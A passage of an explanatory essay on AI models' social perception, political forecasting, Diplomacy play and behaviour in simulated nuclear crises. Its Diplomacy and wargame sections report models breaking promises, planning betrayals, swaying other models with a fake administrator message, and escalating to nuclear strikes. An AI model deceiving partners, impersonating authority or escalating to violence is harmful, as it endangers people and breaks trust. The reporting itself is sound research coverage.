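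Models did much worse at working out where someone is looking, which ought to be easier. *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (2025) tested 111 models on photographs of a person looking at one of several objects. People were almost always right, while 94 of the models did no better than guessing. A model that can choose the right word for the expression in a person's eyes may therefore be unable to tell which object that person is looking at.

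In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested how well more than 350 models could predict viewers' ratings of what was going on in three-second videos of people, some of whom were interacting. Language models that read a one-sentence description of each video predicted the ratings of actions and social interaction better than models that processed the video itself. But people had written those descriptions, so they had already done the hard part, which is recognizing from the video that two people are arguing, for example.

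Models have similar trouble with tone. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested audio models on recordings in which the words and the voice suggested different emotions, and the models mostly went by the words. When the words were neutral, the models tended to call the speaker neutral regardless of how she sounded. *Talking Turns* (2025) found that spoken assistants also had trouble with timing. They sometimes failed to notice when it was their turn, interrupted too aggressively, and rarely made the small "mm-hm" noises that listeners use to encourage a speaker to go on.

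All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Developers can also supply the missing information, since cameras and microphones record glances and pauses even when nobody writes them down. A model doesn't need a body to learn from these recordings, but it does need practice in working out what a glance meant.

How much a model loses without these cues depends on the job. Someone who answers complaints by email can't see the customer's face either, so a model that reads the same emails is at no disadvantage. But a mediator with two angry neighbours in the room relies on seeing which one has stopped listening.

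## Can a model forecast politics and world events?

People who forecast world politics rarely see the decision-makers in person. Like language models, they work mostly from written reports, and even experts forecast badly. Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these forecasts were hardly more accurate than random guesses, and that simple rules, such as assuming the latest trend would continue, did better.

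A few people are much better at forecasting. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found them among thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011, and called the top 2% superforecasters. Most superforecasters stayed near the top the following year, so they hadn't just been lucky. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and then adjust it for the case at hand.

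### Scoring a forecast

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you say there is an 80% chance that two countries will reopen their border by March, you score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they don't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

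The Brier score rewards people for giving the probability they believe. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of *f* scores on average

0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*²

This average is lowest when *f* is 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Forecasting 100% raises it to 0.30, which is worse than always answering 50%. Nobody can average better than 0.21 on events like this one, but anyone can score close to zero by predicting that the sun will rise. So a forecaster's score means little unless you know how hard the questions were.

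### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a running test made entirely of questions whose answers nobody knows yet, which rules out contamination. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published statistics. One is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. If a bet that pays $1 when something happens costs 30 cents, the market's forecast is 30%.

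To compare models with people, Karger and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public in July 2024. The superforecasters' median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when given the market price. Without the price, the best score for a model was 0.136.

A year later, people still disagreed widely about when AI would catch up. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, mentions that the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen seems to have been closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically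 indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The superforecasters hadn't answered any questions since 2024, so the systems were competing against old scores on different questions. The institute therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the score that the market price would have earned. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, calculates that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions, so it ranks higher. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty in other ways.

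"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one in their overall scores would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The figure is about 15% for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. Those gaps could well be luck, but the superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 questions, and a sample that small makes even a real difference hard to detect. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list.

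The institute planned to retest superforecasters in autumn 2026 and replace the old scores, but it doesn't seem to have published any results by early December.

### People and AIs on the same questions

Contests in which people and AIs answer the same questions at the same time don't need this adjustment. The best known is the Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting site Metaculus runs every four months. AIs took first, second and fifth place in the cup that ended in September 2026. It was the first cup an AI had won. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius would infect at least five people who hadn't been passengers.

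The winning AI belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The Hindustan Times notes that entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup also gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which probably helps a program that can check the news at any hour.

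Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, and the ten AI systems that did best on a separate set of qualifying questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals as a team finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a lead far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they were 20 points ahead.

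On yes-or-no questions, the points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals lead by 20 points, the AI team typically gave the right answer 18% less probability than they did. A lead of 0.26 points means 0.3% less.

The best individual forecasters that summer were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more AI systems to the AI team made the team perform worse, and all 274 together finished 12 points behind the professionals.

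In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI wouldn't pass professional forecasters until mid-2027, based on ordinary models with a standard prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that such projections leave out systems built specially for forecasting, which are the ones that nearly tied with the professionals.

### Reading the news

These systems gather information before making a forecast. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for each, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and sets the final probability. A system from the British company Mantic also has access to specialised data behind paywalls. For a question about an Ethiopian election, a system from the company Preseen read results in Amharic from PDFs published by the country's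 election board.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes one such system in detail. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and works like this:

1. The model starts with a probability of 50%.
2. It searches the web, reads a page or fetches some data.
3. It rewrites a short summary of its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the questions still open.
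4. It repeats this up to ten times, then submits a forecast.
5. The whole process runs five times from scratch, and the system averages the five forecasts.

The runs can disagree substantially. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. On one run, the model found that the site used fixed map images rather than Google's maps, which made it doubt that the name would change in time. The system combines the runs by averaging the logarithms of their odds, so a confident run counts for somewhat more than in an ordinary average. For example, runs of 50% and 90% (odds of 1 to 1 and 9 to 1) combine to 75%, while an ordinary average would give 70%.

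Murphy also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. He used 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, after the model's training text ends. The scores below are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average Brier score. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

| What the forecast used | Market questions | Dataset questions |
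|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 67.8 | 59.8 |
| Data tools, no web search | 68.7 | 61.1 |
| Data tools and web search | 77.1 | 61.8 |
| Data tools, web search and the market price | 84.2 | 62.0 |
| The market price or a base rate, with no model | 81.5 | 58.3 |

Using only what it had learned in training, the model did much better than always answering 50%. But searching the web cut its average Brier score on market questions by nearly half, from about 0.098 to 0.052. A good result on ForecastBench therefore depends partly on reading the news, and is weaker evidence than it seems of how much a model learned about politics from its training text. Searching made no clear difference on dataset questions, where the past numbers contain most of the useful information.

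Search also mattered more than the choice of model. Removing it lowered the overall score by 4.6 points, while switching to the weaker Gemini 3 Flash lowered it by 2.3. That fits Cheng and Cotterell's argument that information about the particular case can matter more than a better model. But in 2024, Karger and colleagues found that giving models recent news articles didn't improve their forecasts. Models have since become better at using what they read, and programs like Murphy's let them decide what to look up next.

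Murphy's test was a backtest, meaning that the system forecast events that had already happened by the time he ran it. Backtests are quick, but the answer can leak in. A search engine may return a page that someone updated after the event, and a single sentence there can settle the question. Murphy filtered the results by date, had a model check them for leaks, cut off the data tools at the forecast date and blocked the sites that published the answers. An audit afterwards put the remaining rate of leakage at about 1.5%. When he deliberately let the system see later information, its score on market questions rose from 77.1 to about 91. (It also had the market price in that test, which explains half of the increase.)

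Blocking leaks doesn't make a backtest completely fair. FutureSearch, another company that builds AI forecasters, says that in its own backtest, Claude Opus 5 may have benefited from training text that ended closer to the test dates. Even if that text didn't include the outcomes, it would give the model more recent background and help it choose what to search for. Murphy's system equalled the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, but in a backtest, so the Metaculus contests are better evidence that AI has caught up.

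### Copying the market

The last two rows of the table suggest another objection, that most of the accuracy of Murphy's system on market questions was already in the market price, which other people had produced by betting. The system did worse than the price alone when it wasn't given the price, and better when it was. In the full version, the improvement over the price was too large to be luck, so the model did add something.

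Many systems add nothing to the market price. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, and 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate, after allowing for the few that would look good by chance. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

Forecasters saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the scoring rule uses the more accurate price on the due date. The test was therefore harder than Dominus suggests in describing the 442 as having lost to the price they were shown. Even so, about three-quarters of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price ForecastBench supplied.

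The superforecasters also saw the market prices and used them. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. This makes the comparison with Cassi's system fairer, but ForecastBench therefore can't show how well either would do on questions that nobody is betting on, which are the kind a government or company usually has about its own problems.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The piece cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did, mainly because it relied on market prices. Superforecasters did better than the market before the September 2025 meeting, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market's figure was in the low 90s.

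The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters beat the market by very little. If the market's probability of a cut was 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, compared with 0 for the superforecasters. If the Fed had held rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85. One meeting can't show whether the superforecasters knew something or were overconfident and lucky.

An AI system that only copied the market couldn't make money by betting against it. FutureSearch bets on the exchange Kalshi when its system thinks a price is wrong, and the Hindustan Times reports that its $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many people betting, someone was bound to do extremely well by luck.

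Metaculus's contest between AI systems and professional forecasters is more convincing. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals led by only 1.25 points, and the AI systems couldn't have copied the professionals' forecasts because they couldn't see them.

### Questions that nobody has asked before

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A program can make a good start on either by looking up past data. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data to look up.

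Superforecasters have raised some of the same doubts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to win on ForecastBench by 2028. Some said a win wouldn't mean much, because so many questions concern weather, sport and finance. One pointed out that if enough systems enter, a system will eventually win by luck. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* criticizes the test for having only yes-or-no questions and ignoring the benefits of teamwork and of updating a forecast as news arrives.

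Some of these objections are stronger than others. *Not So Fast* says the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, but Karger and colleagues let them read each other's forecasts and discuss the questions for about half of the nine days. The Metaculus Cup lets people update their forecasts and includes questions about quantities, such as the oil price, and AI won that too. But nobody has published a large comparison on questions about new situations, the kind Good Judgment has in mind, partly because such situations are rare. Nor has anyone tested AI forecasts several years ahead, since good AI forecasters haven't existed that long. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better at those long-range forecasts.

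Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting and works with Preseen, used to think that AI would struggle because it lacks the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people pick up from living among other people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still thinks that AI has worse judgement than people, but no longer thinks that this matters so much. In his view, forecasters often use judgement as a shortcut because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it can look up a base rate where he would have relied on a hunch.

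An experienced political reporter might predict that a prime minister won't survive a scandal because the party's silence feels wrong to her. A program could instead find every similar scandal of the past fifty years, count how many ministers had publicly defended each prime minister by the third day, and work out how often the prime minister survived. The program might well beat the reporter, but only if past silences were recorded in some way. If a handful of people decide the matter privately, a reporter who knows one of them still has an advantage, as Collins would expect.

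Base rates also fail when the world stops behaving as it used to. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives AI as an example. In summer 2026, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. By November, AI had solved one. A single miss proves little, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

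More capable models can do worse when trends break. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) looked at quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, such as a stock price in a bubble or epidemic cases. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible values, perhaps because they were better at spotting the growth and so more confident that it would continue.

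Some of the evidence comes from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports on forecasts of how much gold a civilisation would have later in the game. The forecasts included a low figure that the actual amount should fall below only 10% of the time. In forecasts made 180 or more turns ahead, the actual amount fell below that figure about half of the time.

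### What would happen if

All of these questions are about what will happen. Someone making a decision usually wants to know what would happen under each option, which takes a different kind of forecast.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Alexander's example is whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if electing Democrats does not harm the economy, because a bad economy in 2026 would turn voters against the Republican president's party and might continue into 2027.

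Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. In this table, the election result has no effect at all on the economy.

| Economy in 2026 | Chance of this | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win in 56 of every 100 such cases, and the economy is bad afterwards in about 27 of those (49%). They lose in the other 44, and the economy is bad afterwards in about 13 of those (29%). A correct conditional forecast would therefore put the chance of a bad economy 20 percentage points higher if the Democrats win. A causal forecast, which estimates how much the result itself would change that chance, should be zero.

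Statisticians write the conditional probability of *Y* given *X* as P(*Y* | *X*). They write the causal probability as P(*Y* | do(*X*)), where "do" means that someone makes *X* happen rather than just observing it. This is the same distinction between prediction and intervention as in the example of the friend who always arrives at 7:20.

Prediction markets can't easily answer causal questions, because they can pay out only on what people observe, and nobody observes the economy that would have followed the other election result. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI could get closer by making many conditional forecasts. In the invented example, it would compare its forecasts for Democratic and Republican wins, first assuming a bad 2026 economy and then a good one, and find no difference in either case. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce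 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person about but manageable for a program. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also corrects only for causes that somebody thinks to include and can find out about.

But models first have to be good at conditional forecasts, and until recently they weren't. The institute tested this in about late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they didn't quite understand the questions. The first version of ForecastBench had already shown signs of the problem. It included questions about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen or only the first. The best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130 on a set that included these questions. Superforecasters would have done better, with a score of about 0.076, if their separate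 forecasts were simply combined as though the events were unrelated.

The researchers Alexander spoke to expect models to get better at forecasting politics and world events gradually. In November 2026 they thought models were still worse than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether models were better than an average intelligent person. They expect to have a better answer from a new test within a few months.

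Causal forecasts are harder to test because history happens only once. Lee and colleagues use Freeciv, a strategy game that can be replayed as often as researchers like. They save a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on each civilisation's cities, technology, money and wars. They ask questions such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test a causal forecast, they change one thing in the saved game and play on from there to see what happens.

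Even the ordinary forecasts are difficult. Of the nine main models, the best, GPT-5.1, had an average Brier score of 0.220, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.313. On the most distant questions, 210 turns ahead, the nine averaged 0.264, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the reports doesn't explain their poor forecasts. People may find the task just as hard. In a small pilot, the average forecast of ten participants was no better than treating every range of values as equally likely.

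For the causal test, Lee and colleagues either turned one civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 gold. They asked models for forecasts with and without telling them about the change, and compared both sets of forecasts with what happened in the altered game. All nine models forecast slightly better on average when they knew about the change.

A further check on Claude Opus 4.5 makes this harder to interpret. Adding an "if" clause that changed nothing barely changed its Brier score, from 0.169 to 0.165. But when the clause was about becoming a republic, the score rose to 0.360, far worse than always answering 50%. Both results could be right if the altered games were much harder to predict and knowing about the change helped a little. Opus may also have badly misjudged what a republic does in the game.

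Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations. The experiments used only two kinds of change, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The other civilisations in the game follow fixed rules, so a model that learned to forecast the effects of its moves there could still misjudge a real government, which would also be trying to forecast the model's moves.

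## Can a model negotiate and plan as a state would?

In the board game Diplomacy, every player tries to forecast what the others will do. Seven players each control one European power and compete for important places on the map called supply centres. Whoever controls more than half of them wins. Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players. Everyone then writes down orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can support another unit's move, even if it belongs to another player, so much of the talk is about who will support whom, but players don't have to keep their promises.

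### Cicero

In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players it was a program. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planner, which chose the moves. The language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and was pretrained on internet text before training on 12.9 million messages from games between people.

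The planner gave the language model its own planned moves and the moves to request from the recipient, and the language model wrote a message to match. Expert players judged 87% of the model's messages consistent with the state of the game when it had information about both the board and the plan, compared with 62% when it had neither. Other programs then filtered out messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

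A planner trained to copy human players is unlikely to play much better than they do, as titotal observed about chess. Bakhtin and colleagues also found that such programs fail easily, because they learn misleading links between what people say and what they do. For instance, if people usually carry out the moves they have just discussed, a program that copies them may carry out a plan it has discussed even when the plan ruins its own position.

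Another way is self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, some self-play methods will eventually find a strategy that nobody can beat on average. That guarantee doesn't hold when players need allies. A program that learned to drive only among copies of itself might learn to keep left, which would work among the copies but not on American roads. An earlier self-play program was better than any human at two-player versions of Diplomacy, but did badly in games with several people because it didn't play as potential allies expected.

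Cicero's planner combined the two. It assumed that each player wants a good result but tends to play as people usually do in that position, after those messages. The predicted probability of a move *a* is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ)

where τ is the probability that a program copying human players gives the move, *Q* is how much the move is worth to the player, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for straying from human play. This is the same formula that keeps an assistant close to its base model in post-training.

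Suppose France has promised to leave your coast alone, and people who send such messages keep their word 80% of the time. If breaking the promise would gain France 0.1 and λ is also 0.1, the formula gives about a 40% chance of betrayal. If the gain is 0.3 instead, the chance is 83%. Cicero could therefore give a promise less weight without detecting a lie. It used a smaller λ when choosing its own moves, so they could depart further from human habits than the moves it predicted for other players.

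In 40 games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. No message in the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing a program. But players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

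Cicero shows that a program can predict people well enough to cooperate with them and beat them, at least in a game with fixed rules and tens of thousands of past games to learn from. It is weaker evidence of negotiating skill. Wongkamjan and colleagues later concluded that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than good communication. Cicero also did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, which diplomats constantly have to consider.

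### General models at the same board

Current assistants can play Diplomacy without a separate planner or any special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. But between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, and the models often left their units in place.

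Instructions greatly affected how well the models played. Telling them that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", among other advice, cut the share of Mistral-Small's orders to hold position from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing as France, won nine games out of ten instead of three. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, the project's team reports that more aggressive instructions also turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a strong one. A poor result may therefore reflect a model's default caution more than a lack of ability.

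Duffy and colleagues also had GPT-4o check whether four models kept their promises. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%, with the other two in between. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units. Some of these failures may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and models often get support orders wrong.

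It is unclear how well these models would negotiate with people. When Duffy and colleagues had models try to win over hostile players, all controlled by Mistral-Small, a fake administrator message demanding obedience improved relations more than twice as much as the best ordinary method of persuasion. Such a message would presumably annoy a person. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a specially trained language model that did well against earlier programs, including a version of Cicero without its full planner, but the games it played had no messages.

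### Simulated nuclear crises

Simulated crises, unlike Diplomacy, have no record of thousands of earlier games to show what people would do. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models of the time run invented countries. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one not trained on human ratings.

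*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or just stated the team's decision. Giving the simulated players different backgrounds and preferences didn't make them behave like people with those traits. This is a more serious version of the problem with digital twins.

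Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. They played 21 games as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. Assess the situation and how far to trust the opponent.
2. Forecast the opponent's next action.
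3. Announce an intention, then secretly choose an action, which could be different.

The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to destroying the enemy's capital. Payne gave each action a number to measure escalation, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Only the last two columns of the table include the three games in which a model played itself.

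| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions close to what it announced | Average error in forecasting the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 149 points |

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went further than nuclear warnings. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

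Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* would therefore be an accurate headline about the study, though it would reflect Payne's rule more than nuclear war itself.

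GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that training on human ratings taught it restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He can't confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. The games with deadlines also had different stories, some much more frightening. In one, the model was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

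### Did the models escalate, or did the game?

Payne's rules also reward escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. Threats to destroy cities gain much more territory once either side has used a nuclear weapon. A player that understood this would escalate regardless of its views on nuclear war. The rules can't fully explain the models' escalation, though, since GPT-5.2 mostly held back in open-ended games with the same scoring.

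In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, put models in a crisis between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models could set their own goals and make any move they liked. They avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

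They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and how freely players could choose their moves, so they don't know which difference mattered. They estimate that a few hundred games with one model, varying the goals and the choice of moves separately, could answer this.

The models' training text is another possible cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, observe that the classic books on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and that few writers have explained how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. This is another case of reporting bias, made worse because some of the text was written to frighten its readers.

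This explanation is plausible, but it also predicts escalation in League and Dawson's first two games, and they found none. Their Napoleonic wargames are better evidence that models sometimes repeat what they have read. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

Comparing models with human players doesn't show how a real crisis would go. People in a wargame know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games push players towards action more than real life does. Panda and Reddie still think human games are worth running, because the players bring professional experience and can explain afterwards why they acted. They argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war.

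### Asking for advice more than once

A model is more likely to advise an official than to run a country. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models as advisers in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote the scenarios. They varied which country the model was advising and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every question five times.

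In a crisis, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Recommendations to threaten or use them ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Payne's figures are much higher, partly because they count whole games rather than single decisions. His games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include one. Payne's result is still well above that, possibly because of the rules and stories in his games.

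The models often gave inconsistent advice on the same question, which an official who asked only once would have no way of knowing. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. DeepSeek did this on 42%.

The advice also varied by country. Averaged across models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States in otherwise identical situations. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike much less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English, in a game that was otherwise identical.

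Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because countries really do have different nuclear policies. Of the answers advising China that they reviewed by hand, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They cite an earlier evaluation, based on United Nations Security Council records, which found that models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Here too, prejudice is hard to separate from a judgement about what the countries had done.

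Jensen and colleagues didn't ask experts to answer the same questions, so their results don't show whether the models' advice was better or worse than a person's. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of diplomacy. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which is how most real agreements begin.

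### Strategy and particular leaders

The models in Payne's study discussed credibility, bluffing and the danger of looking weak, though they had no detailed instruction in any of these ideas. Their training text included the work of strategists, and they can apply the theory to an invented crisis. Predicting a particular opponent's next move is a different skill, and these forecasts are the only part of the study with right answers. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time. Judging how good that is would require comparing it with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move.

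The worst mistakes came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. It noted that GPT-5.2 had never followed through on its nuclear threats but might do so out of desperation. Claude predicted a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Gemini made a similar mistake before an all-out attack. Like the models that knew Mary hadn't seen the mould, Claude and Gemini identified the important fact but didn't use it in their predictions.

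Real leaders are even harder to simulate, because much of what would explain their decisions is private. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and military representatives in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Its instructions were to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation. The exercise could help the officers practise, but a convincing performance wouldn't show that Russia would act that way.

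Forecasting questions about what a government will do by a certain date have answers, but none of them concerns a nuclear war. The closest record of leaders facing one is the 43 hours of recorded meetings between President Kennedy and his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Models' training data includes how that crisis ended, so asking them to predict it would mostly test recall. Researchers could change the facts until the models no longer recognised the crisis, but then nobody would know what Kennedy would have done in the altered situation.

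## Can a model that learned from text change people's minds?

In Payne's simulated crises, the models threatened and deceived each other but never had to convince a person. Convincing someone means changing their opinions, and predicting those opinions accurately isn't enough to do that.

### Learning to persuade without practice

One reason to expect models to be bad at changing people's minds is that they learn from text what people do, believe and want, but get almost no practice at influencing anyone. During pretraining, a model never tries an argument on someone and switches to another when it fails. Human ratings later provide some feedback, but raters judge whether a reply is good, which is different from being persuaded by it.

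A developer would have to pay many people to argue with a model to give it real practice at persuasion. Models could practise on each other more cheaply, but they might learn the wrong lessons. In the Diplomacy experiments, for example, the best way to win over hostile models was to send a fake message from an administrator. If this argument is right, even very advanced models should remain clumsy in dealing with people long after they have mastered mathematics.

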